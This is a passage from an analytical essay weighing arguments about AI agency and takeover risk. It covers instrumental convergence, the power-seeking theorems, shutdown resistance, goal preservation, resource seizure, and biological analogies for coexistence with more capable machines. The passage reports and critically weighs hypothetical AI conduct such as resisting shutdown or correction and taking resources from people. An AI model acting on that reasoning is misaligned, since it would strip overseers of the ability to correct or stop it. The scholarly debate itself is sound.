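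These rankings depend partly on the setting in which a model is tested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models ranked 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no setting. The overall order was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or when given no setting. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives therefore looks more like a result of the particular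 setting in which it was measured than a fixed value.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They found coherent rankings in seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that if a piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges that did not see the promises chose the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since the pieces they wrote when urged to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also did worse when success would fund something harmful, so the stakes can affect their effort even though their own rankings did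 not.

This is a serious problem for the view that the rankings are goals. People usually work a little harder for a cause they value more, though a professional translator might not.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to supporting Mazeika and colleagues. They had 20 models choose tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models avoided long versions of dull tasks, such as alphabetising, more than long versions of creative ones, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that called for the kind of text they write when given no task. Again, the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for dull work. But the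 preference for familiar output may be little more than a tendency to produce probable text.

Human writing therefore seems able to give a model dispositions that nobody asked for. These resemble a temperament more than a project, and they don't include a preference that the model holds across settings and works to satisfy. Marks and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some agency lies outside the character, in the network that plays it. At one extreme, the network is an alien actor with its own purposes. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine, and only the character has aims. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

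### Selection among systems

In an 1863 letter, Samuel Butler proposed that people would breed machines by keeping the ones that served them best. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a modern form of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that descendants resemble their predecessors, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, because developers produce many versions, reuse code, data and trained networks in the next ones, and drop those that lose customers.

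Traits that keep a system in use will become more common. A system may stay in use because it is useful, but also because it is hard to replace or looks better in tests than it is. This can happen without anyone intending it or any system wanting it at first. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour those that hand over more control to machines, which limits how selective any of them can be about the systems they use.

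Selection can produce an unwelcome aim only if the trait passes from one version to the next and the people doing the selecting either miss it or profit from it. They can also select for the opposite, as breeders did when they made dogs more docile than wolves. Developers likewise test for obedience and retrain models that lack it. Commercial AI has also had few generations so far by biological standards. Still, Mazeika and colleagues found that current models moderately favour outcomes in which systems like themselves multiply. They call this work preliminary, and such a preference could come from human text without any selection.

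One experiment suggests that selection can begin with almost nothing. For *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a virtual "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the combined code for a limited number of steps and separated the two halves. The researchers gave the programs no task and did not score them, but a program could overwrite itself or its partner because code and data shared the same string.

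In 40 per cent of runs, the soup changed abruptly within 16,000 rounds, when programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and took over. This could happen even with random mutation switched off, because programs changed one another whenever they interacted. In another very simple programming language, however, the team never saw a self-copying program arise, although such programs are possible in it.

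A self-copying program is still not an agent. It runs the same copying loop whatever happens around it, and if the loop breaks, it has no other way to copy itself and doesn't search for one. Boudry said he would change his mind about machine drives if AI systems copied themselves in the wild and competed for millions of rounds, and this experiment suggests that the copying, at least, can start unprompted. Agency would also require an environment in which copiers that find ways around obstacles outlast those that don't. The soup offers little of that selection, and life on Earth took a very long time to develop agency.

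### From tools to agents

Companies can also build agents on purpose. Ngo predicted that if several training methods worked, economic pressure would push researchers toward those that produced the most agentic systems. A system that works out how to reach a goal by means nobody taught it is worth more than one that needs instructions at every step. He wrote that a system doing a job like running a company would have to weigh consequences years ahead.

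Suppose a traveller uses a program that lists flights. To save time, the traveller lets it book them too, and then rebook when an airline cancels. Later the traveller gives it a standing instruction to keep travel costs down, lets it remember past trips, and stops checking each purchase. The traveller asked for every change, and each was sensible, but together they turned a search tool into an agent with a budget, a memory and a goal that has no end point.

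Developers already build AI agents deliberately and sell them as ordinary products. People want this agency and set the ends it serves. But building agents also creates the conditions that the other accounts depend on. Ngo thought that long tasks in the open world would train persistence, and a misplaced target can do more damage when a system pursues a standing goal than when it answers a single question.

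### Could builders leave agency out?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people were mistaken to imagine advanced AI as a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued for starting from the AI systems that already exist. A long report the next year described an alternative made up of many separate services. One translates, another designs circuits, and another checks the design. Each has a limited task and hands over a result. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI itself. *Book Review*, a blog post on that report, gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease but is still just a translation app.

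Drexler took the comparison with living things further in *The Resource Frame* (2025). An organism must act to survive, and its species must reproduce to last. Software can sit unused and lose nothing, and people can copy, update or start it whenever they need it. Continuity and a drive to act are therefore optional for AI. This agrees with LeCun's point about evolution, but Drexler's wording is more careful, because "optional" means only that builders can leave these features out, not that they will.

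Drexler's critics mostly focus on that gap. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his model suggests that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, but there may be pressures in that direction. The traveller's convenience is one such pressure. Ngo instead argues that a group can be an agent even if none of its members is much of one. If developers train services to cooperate closely, the collection may pursue goals in a way that no single service does.

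Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that a system can have the abilities without the agency. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) argues that a system that completes long, hard tasks must keep finding new ways to reach a particular result when unexpected things happen. Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this behavior, whatever goes on inside the machine. He accepted at the time that language models showed no preferences that were consistent over time, except when a prompt or a surrounding program was meant to supply some. In the LessWrong discussion, one objection was that a person can draw up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that the question is whether one can do such a task without wanting anything at all.

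Soares's claim is convincing for a system that carries out a long plan alone, but weaker for one that drafts a plan and stops, leaving people to ask again when something goes wrong. Using the second kind of system is slower, though, and customers may not accept that.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent without being an agent. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would keep track of how uncertain they are. Developers would train the system to give accurate probabilities and would give it nothing to achieve in the world. It could help with science, and it could also check an ordinary agent's actions in advance by estimating the probability that each would do harm. If the estimate were above a fixed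 limit, the action would not go ahead.

Any user could turn the Scientist AI into the planner of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best bring about some result and carrying it out. Forecasts can also change what they forecast, as when a prediction of a bank run starts one, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make predictions that cause their own fulfilment. A system used as a guard also has to recognise harm that a clever agent may have reason to disguise. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, and his greater optimism in January 2026 came from this line of research. His renewed warnings in November are consistent with that optimism, because a safe design protects people only if companies use it.

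### Planned agents with unplanned aims

Wholly unplanned agency is the hardest kind to find in this evidence. One clear case would be a learned optimiser inside a system trained only to predict, but none of these experiments shows one. The self-copying programs in *Computational Life* arose without a plan, but they are not agents. Selection among commercial systems could change what agents pursue, but it starts with agents that people built deliberately.

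Langosco and colleagues intended to train an agent in CoinRun, and only the goal it learned was unexpected. Language models are a mixed case. Nobody designed the characters that a network learns from human writing, but companies deliberately turn one of them into an assistant and give it tools. In the traveller's program, both the agency and the aim are planned, at least until its training or long-running task adds something else.

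On present evidence, independent agency is most likely to come from people who build an agent on purpose and get its aims partly wrong. That weakens LeCun's claim that machines will want to dominate only if someone hardwires the desire. Even builders who don't want an ambitious machine have strong commercial reasons to make one that pursues its goals persistently, and they can't yet choose exactly what those goals will be. The unplanned aims in these experiments are still small, such as running to the right, hoarding keys and avoiding dull work.

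## The case that more capable machines would dominate

An agent that hoards keys in a video game is no threat to anyone. Many researchers think a similar mistake would be dangerous in a machine far more capable than its makers, and they often explain why by pointing to what one clever species has done to all the others. Richard Ngo gave this second species argument one of its most careful statements. *AGI safety from first principles* breaks it into four premises:

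1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so they will aim at outcomes we would not want.
4. Such systems will end up in control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident that people will build the systems, and next most confident that misaligned agents, if they existed, would gain control. He writes that whether they would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict the systems and how well governments cooperate.

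The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) has a much shorter version. Its one premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith warns that this is "very far from airtight logic", but he uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, sometimes adding that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He also says that comparing AI to an alien invasion has an obvious weakness, because "we get to build the aliens in question". Builders can't yet choose a machine's aims exactly, but they can influence those aims far more than chimpanzees ever influenced ours.

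### Calculators and culture

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, lists objections to the inference that greater intelligence leads to control. One is that "cognitive abilities" covers many skills, and it is unclear which of them a species needs in order to dominate. A calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people.

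Ngo's wording partly answers this. He is concerned with the tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control", which presumably include planning, persuading, inventing things and running organisations, none of which a calculator does. But this answer makes it harder to show that a given machine is intelligent in the relevant sense. *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that people switch between two meanings of intelligence, a set of mental skills and the ability to achieve goals of any kind. In the second sense, a more intelligent machine achieves its goals almost by definition. High scores on reasoning tests don't establish intelligence in that sense, because achieving goals also takes money, allies, factories and time.

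The objection from culture is more serious. AI Impacts suggests that humans may dominate because they can communicate and store what they learn, not because each of them is so clever. *When Machines Improve Machines* similarly argues that new tools come out of the whole world economy, which each agent depends on entirely but adds to only modestly. On this view, even a brilliant machine would be one more contributor, relying on chip factories and power stations that people run.

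The usual reply is that AI systems could have a culture too. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and systems that improve one another to matter a great deal as AI moves past the human level. The discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that AI systems would be much faster than people, and that copies of one system could work together more coherently than any corporation. Language models also start with much of human culture, because developers train them on it. So even if the objection is right, people could still lose control, though to something more like a rival civilisation than a lone genius, and they would have some time while the machines still depended on human industry.

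Ngo also concedes, in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence. LeCun says machines lack this drive, so the comparison with our own species is incomplete unless something else would make machines behave as if they had it. Instrumental convergence is supposed to have that effect.

### How different goals could lead to the same plans

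In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that even systems with harmless goals would develop "drives", tendencies that would be "present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), his conference presentation of the paper, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Like the coffee robot, it would resist being switched off because it could not pursue its goal while off. Omohundro also expected it to hack into other computers, copy itself and seize resources, regardless of whom it hurt.

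Omohundro argued from economics that almost every sufficiently powerful system would come to behave as though it were maximising a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without becoming better off. He thought a machine able to improve itself would find and remove such weaknesses. It would also protect its utility function from change, he argued. A chess-playing machine, for example, would resist being given a new goal because it would then play less chess.

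In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that an agent would remove every such weakness, since it loses little by keeping inconsistencies that it expects no one to exploit. But he agreed with Omohundro on the main point. His paper gave the idea its standard form, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience.

Bostrom's argument has two parts. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care about nothing except counting grains of sand. The second, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals,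 becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom dislikes calling these "drives" because an agent can pursue a goal just because it is useful. Few people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek a lot of resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, since each check makes it very slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If checking has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better, the machine never has a reason to stop.

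Bostrom also set out exceptions, which people quote less often. An agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Agents that compete with others of similar strength may find that expansion isn't worthwhile. His most alarming conclusions concern a *singleton*, an agent with no significant rivals, which could take what it liked and remove anything that threatened it.

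### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether any of this can be proved. It uses the same kind of mathematical model as Russell's coffee robot, but considers what an agent would do under many different goals.

A machine can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one outcome. Staying on lets the machine choose any one of four other outcomes and remain there. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the values it gives the five outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome has the same chance, one in five, of being the best. Four of the five lie behind staying on, so

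P(staying on is best) = 4/5

If staying on leads to *n* possible outcomes and shutting down leads to one, the probability that the machine stays on is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99. It usually stays on because the outcome it values most is usually one it can reach only by staying on, not because it places special value on its own survival.

The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any five different values, such as 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in only 24 of them, so the machine does better by staying on in the other 96. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if the options one choice leaves open contain a copy of the options another leaves open, at least as many assignments favour the first choice as the second. When they write that something holds for "most" goals,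 they mean this kind of majority.

One definition of a position's power is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's value is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A machine that can still pick the best of four outcomes has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four draws. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive therefore serves most possible goals, including those unrelated to the game's score.

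Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proof. It covers agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. A choice that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be the best one, and they construct a case in which it is best for only a third of goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to agents that act far from optimally, and found the same tendency toward power in many decision-making systems that people can redirect toward different goals.

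### Goals that developers have shaped

The four-fifths figure reflects our ignorance of the machine's goal, but developers do not choose goals at random. They might train a machine to shut down when asked. Suppose the values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training adds 0.5 to the value of shutting down. The chance that staying on is best falls from 80 per cent to about 31 per cent. If training adds 0.9, it falls below 2 per cent.

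Training could instead lower the value a machine places on shutdown. A developer who rewards finished tasks may do this unintentionally, because a machine that is off finishes nothing. Subtracting 0.5 from that value raises the chance that staying on is best to more than 99 per cent. Whether training raises or lowers the value depends on what developers reward and what the machine learns from it, so we can't predict the effect by counting outcomes.

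In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If you swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to becoming one. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding these crimes greatly increases the number of possible assignments of values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

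Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how we count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. In the small example, if we split shutdown into six harmless outcomes and give each its own independent value, the chance that staying on is best drops from 4/5 to 4/10. An intelligent machine would presumably see that the six are really the same. But if that is a reason to reject the new count, it's hard to see why we should have trusted the original, which also depended on how we divided up the outcomes.

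These objections are convincing against any attempt to infer the probability that a real machine resists shutdown from the number of possible goals. They have less force when we already know something about the machine's goal. For example, a machine that cares only about chess has a reason to stay on, regardless of how many other goals are possible.

### What holds for an unknown goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is some truth in the claim about power, and he tries to state it without assuming much about the agent's goals or surroundings. His agent faces a decision tree, where it chooses at some points and chance decides at others, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, and so produces a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome.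 Tarsney defines an agent's position at any moment as the set of lotteries it can still obtain, and a wider set means more power.

He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but treats its utilities as unknown. A *random agent* gets its utilities from a probability distribution that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, gives every range of possible utilities a nonzero probability, and makes the agent certain to care about something. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

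"Wider" can mean several things, and Tarsney's results depend on which of them we use.

| One position gives more power than another if | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| it offers all the other's lotteries and some extra ones | More likely to choose it, but not certain |
| it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| it would offer all the other's lotteries and some extra ones after a relabelling of the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it, and sometimes exactly as likely |
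| it would extend the other's range in every direction after a relabelling of the outcomes | More likely to choose it, but not certain |

The result in the top row holds because the agent can get anything from the larger set that it could get from the smaller one, and for some possible goals one of the extra lotteries is better. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a machine that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off, and it can get other results as well. Tarsney argues that free information and all-purpose resources such as money fit too, with some idealisation. His agents may also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to gain a more powerful position.

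In practice, each of two options usually closes off something the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, it compares two positions. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

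An easy-to-please agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0. It expects 1 from position A, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 from position B. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 from position A and 1/2 from position B. So we can't say which position an agent will prefer unless we know something about its goal.

Now suppose that both agents can also have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This gives each an expected utility of 1, the maximum. No other position is better for any agent, whatever its goal, so the trade-offs that made positions A and B impossible to rank no longer matter. Expected utility also changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents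 that have a good chance of overwhelming power.

The example also shows a limit that he mentions. The hard-to-please agent doubles its prospects by taking absolute power, but the easy-to-please agent already had 1 in position A and gains nothing. An agent with good prospects may not be willing to give up or risk much for power. And we can learn relatively little from the result about a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power.

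Tarsney leaves two large questions open. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he doesn't show that gaining power means taking it from others. For example, in a group of friends who would all accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

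### Destruction through indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect a contest between people and superintelligent machines, and think people would lose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence could wipe us out without being hostile to us. They start from the gap between what training rewards and the goals a system acquires. Evolution left a similar gap in humans, who evolved to seek energy-rich food and then invented sweeteners with no calories.

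A superintelligence could end up wanting any of a vast number of strange things, and very few of them would be best served by a world full of healthy, free people. It could build better workers than us, so it would not need our labour for long, and we would have little to sell it. But it would have a use for the matter and energy around us, and its power plants and computers might heat the Earth until people could not live here. It would also have a reason to act against us early, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

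This case is strong because it assumes little about the machine's motives. A maximiser will give up any amount of something it doesn't value for a little more of something it does. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, develops a mathematical version of the argument, taking up Omohundro's worry that harmless goals could have very harmful side effects. Their model, as Tarsney describes it, divides the world into regions, and the agent decides how to allocate resources among them. Suppose people live in one region and the agent's goal does not depend on what happens there. Resources left in that region do nothing for the goal, so the agent will take them whenever using them elsewhere would advance its goal more than moving them would set it back.

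There might also be little time to correct a mistake. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing AI that can do science and engineering at a high level, and plausibly within three months or a year.

Thorstad's paper makes a serious reply to this kind of argument, though it doesn't discuss the book. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

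Similarly, a machine can have somewhat wrong goals and still be safe, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be catastrophic, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed everything people stand to lose. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that training would produce such a machine. He thinks experiments like the keys-and-chests one tell us little, because those systems were very simple and language models understand a great deal about morality.

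To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives.

This test is the weakest part of his reply. It shows that the model can identify the answer people would approve of, but a superintelligence that cared nothing for us could do that too. The bank robbery is a better argument, since people with imperfect values mostly do manage to live together. But most of them could never take over the world, so their restraint is only weak evidence about agents that could. Thorstad answers that most normal people would find world domination unappealing anyway. That is probably true of people, but the dispute is about whether it will be true of machines.

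### How wrong the goals would have to be

The second species argument depends most heavily on the step from goals that are somewhat wrong to goals that give people almost no weight. Ngo is less sure that AI systems will be agents with large-scale goals, and that premise is far from certain. But companies already have commercial reasons to build agents that can handle bigger and longer jobs. They have no comparable reason to build agents that don't care about people, so that indifference would have to come from a large failure of training.

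A machine that cared only a little about humans might still let us live. Suppose it could eventually use the resources of a billion planets like ours. It would give up only about a billionth of what it could have by leaving the Earth alone. If it cared about our survival even a millionth as much as it cared about all those resources, it would spare us. But the same concern would be far too weak to protect us in the early years, when the Earth was all the machine had.

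People could also survive without being partners. A machine could feed and protect them with few resources while making every important decision itself. Letting them keep a real say could be much riskier for the machine, because they might switch it off or change its goals. It would accept that risk only if it valued people's control over their own future or still needed something from them. An agent with strong rivals may well need human allies, whatever its values. Once it could achieve its goals without anyone's help, whether people kept that say would depend only on its values.

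## The case for coexistence from biology

The second species argument relies on one example, the rise of humans over the other animals. But strong species all over the world live beside weaker ones, usually without wiping them out. This is why some people who accept that machines may become powerful and badly misaligned still expect humans to survive. Other writers, several of them biologists, doubt that humans and machines will stay separate. They compare the two to the microbes that joined long ago to form the kind of cell our bodies are made of.

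### Three ways to live with a stronger species

Defenders of the argument about separate species accept that a machine might seek power and might want things that conflict with what people want. But they argue that conflicting aims are normal in nature, and that most species that have them settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference.

Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is mutualism, in which the geladas help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away, so the wolves do better by leaving the young alone. Mutualism can survive an enormous difference in power, as it has between humans and bees. Humans could exterminate bees if they tried hard enough, but bees pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. In 10,000 BC, a bee that could reason about the future would have been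 right to think that humans would become immensely powerful and that this was risky. But if it had understood pollination, it might also have foreseen that humans would want to keep bees alive.

People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other. Each can hurt the other, but swimming around jellyfish is easier than trying to wipe them out. Similarly, rival criminal gangs often divide up territory because a desperate enemy fights back harder, and the losses from destroying it would outweigh the gains. The gangs still fight, but one seldom destroys the other.

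Indifference is the most common relation between species. People neither avoid plankton nor cooperate with it, and most never think about it. A machine that spent its time mastering Go might take as little notice of us. Defenders of the argument admit that indifference can kill, as human indifference has killed many rainforest species. If a machine wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an astrophysics experiment, it could destroy civilisation without being hostile to us.

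On this view, greater capability gives no reason to expect worse outcomes than nature usually produces, even though a machine far more capable than any animal might not have to settle for these arrangements. Capability makes every option easier. A very capable machine would find it easier to attack us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us. It could talk to us, for example, whereas people can't explain a job to an ant. Similarly, if people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish at once, they probably still wouldn't exterminate jellyfish, because a diver could use the same device on the one jellyfish in the way.

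That conclusion goes too far, because it considers only what each option costs and leaves out what it is worth. Let attacking people be worth *A* to a machine and cost *a*, and let avoiding them be worth *B* and cost *b*. If the machine becomes *k* times as capable and all its costs fall in proportion, attacking is the better choice when

*A* − *a*/*k* > *B* − *b*/*k*

If an attack would gain the machine 10 and lose it 12, while avoidance would gain it 6 and lose it 3, attacking would leave it 2 worse off and avoidance 3 better off. When the machine is four times as capable, both losses fall to a quarter, so attacking brings a net gain of 7 and avoidance only 5.25. Attacking becomes the better choice because only the large loss it involved had protected people. The formula can also favour peace. If people are worth more to the machine alive than anything it would gain by removing them, a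 sufficiently capable machine will leave them alone. The argument's defenders are therefore right that capability doesn't settle the matter by itself. But capability does remove the losses that restrain animals, and the outcome then depends on what the machine values.

People could offer a machine labor or knowledge that it values. If it wanted rare orchids, for example, it might find it cheaper to locate them itself and have people dig them up than to build robots to collect them. It might also want people to teach it about emotion or taste, or to train its robots. The training would end once the robots had learned the job, and Licklider's symbiosis between people and computers has the same weakness.

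### Which species humans would resemble

How often relations between species turn out badly depends on which species we count. Suppose a powerful species shares the world with 1,000 others. It never goes where 950 of them live, but it wants the land that the other 50 live on, and 40 of those 50 die out. The extinction rate is 4 per cent overall, but 80 per cent among the species living on land it wants. People have never encountered many of the species in the ocean, so a count of all relations will make coexistence look very common.

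Humans don't seem much like plankton in this respect. AI systems need electricity, metals, land and cooling water, which people use too. The overlap is only partial, since machines don't need fertile soil and could run in deserts where few people want to live. But humans take up a lot of room and would be hard to overlook.

The relations we can observe today are also a biased sample, because they include only species that have survived, such as geladas and Ethiopian wolves. If another monkey species once lived beside a predator that did not learn to leave its young alone, that species may have gone extinct.

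William Haseltine, a biologist formerly at Harvard Medical School, goes further than most in comparing AI with living things. In *A New Form Of Life*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Haseltine (2026) argues that AI counts as life because it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and takes energy from its surroundings. It depends on data centres that people build, but he doesn't think this disqualifies it, because a virus also does nothing until it enters a cell.

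Haseltine writes that the possible outcomes "range from extinction to partnership" and that neither can be ruled out on principle (quoted by the software engineer Joe Huffman in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?*, 2026). This caution seems right. Influenza is also alive by his definition, so knowing that something is alive doesn't help us much to predict how it will treat its neighbours. His view is also a problem for LeCun's argument from evolution, although for now people do most of the copying and selecting, so AI is more like a breed of dog than a wild species.

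Huffman finds more hope in the essay, particularly in its suggestion that space may suit AI better than Earth does. Space has abundant energy and raw materials, so AI would have less reason to wipe out living things to get Earth's. Species often coexist because they live in different places. But AI systems would start out on Earth, where the chip factories are, so the attractions of space would do little to protect people in the early years.

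### What people have done to other mammals

Our own record is the most obvious evidence about how a dominant species treats weaker ones, and biomass measures part of it. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, put humans at about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock at 0.1 and wild mammals at 0.007, figures that *Statistics to open your eyes* (2019) reproduces. Wild mammals therefore make up about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight. Later estimates in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) are similar, with humans at 36 per cent, livestock and pets at 59 per cent, and wild mammals at 5 per cent.

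Much of the shift is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, the Weizmann Institute of Science reports in *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

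These estimates of the weight of the world's wild mammals are rough. Researchers had worldwide population counts for only about 6 per cent of land species and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Critics using another method got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten species accounted for about 85 per cent of that weight and that the method gives unreasonably large populations. Estimates for the time before humans spread are even less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that many people who cite them ignore the uncertainty. But Our World in Data finds that no reasonable change of assumptions would bring today's wild share anywhere near 10 per cent.

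The oldest losses are the most relevant to the argument about capability, because they came long before industry. Ritchie (2021), a researcher at Our World in Data, writes that more than 178 of the world's largest mammal species died out when there were probably fewer than five million people. Climate may have played a part. But *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found that 91 per cent had declined. The timing fitted the spread of humans better than changes in climate, and the largest animals declined most. The study estimates that the total weight of large animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over 50,000 years. The hunters presumably killed for food and did not intend to wipe out any species.

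Extinction counts alone give a much milder impression. Since the 1850s, the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of their species have died out. Something similar has happened in the Caatinga, a large dry forest region in Brazil. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* surveyed 51 mammal species and found that 37 had lost more than half of their range there. The total weight of mammals at an average site had fallen by 77 per cent. If 70 per cent of humanity died, our species would survive with about two and a half billion people, but hardly anyone would call that coexistence.

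These figures weaken the claim that most relations between species end tolerably. That may be true of species in general, but large animals have done badly when people wanted their land or could use their bodies, and humans are large animals too.

People have also sometimes protected other species. In the Caatinga, the places with the most mammals left are protected areas. The ban on commercial whaling is about 40 years old, and though whales have recovered only partially, people largely stopped killing them while still able to continue. Whales could not retaliate, so the balance of power does not explain the ban. People came to want whales to exist, or at least to want a future supply of them. We could hope that machines would come to value people in a similar way before doing comparable harm to us.

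### Domestication

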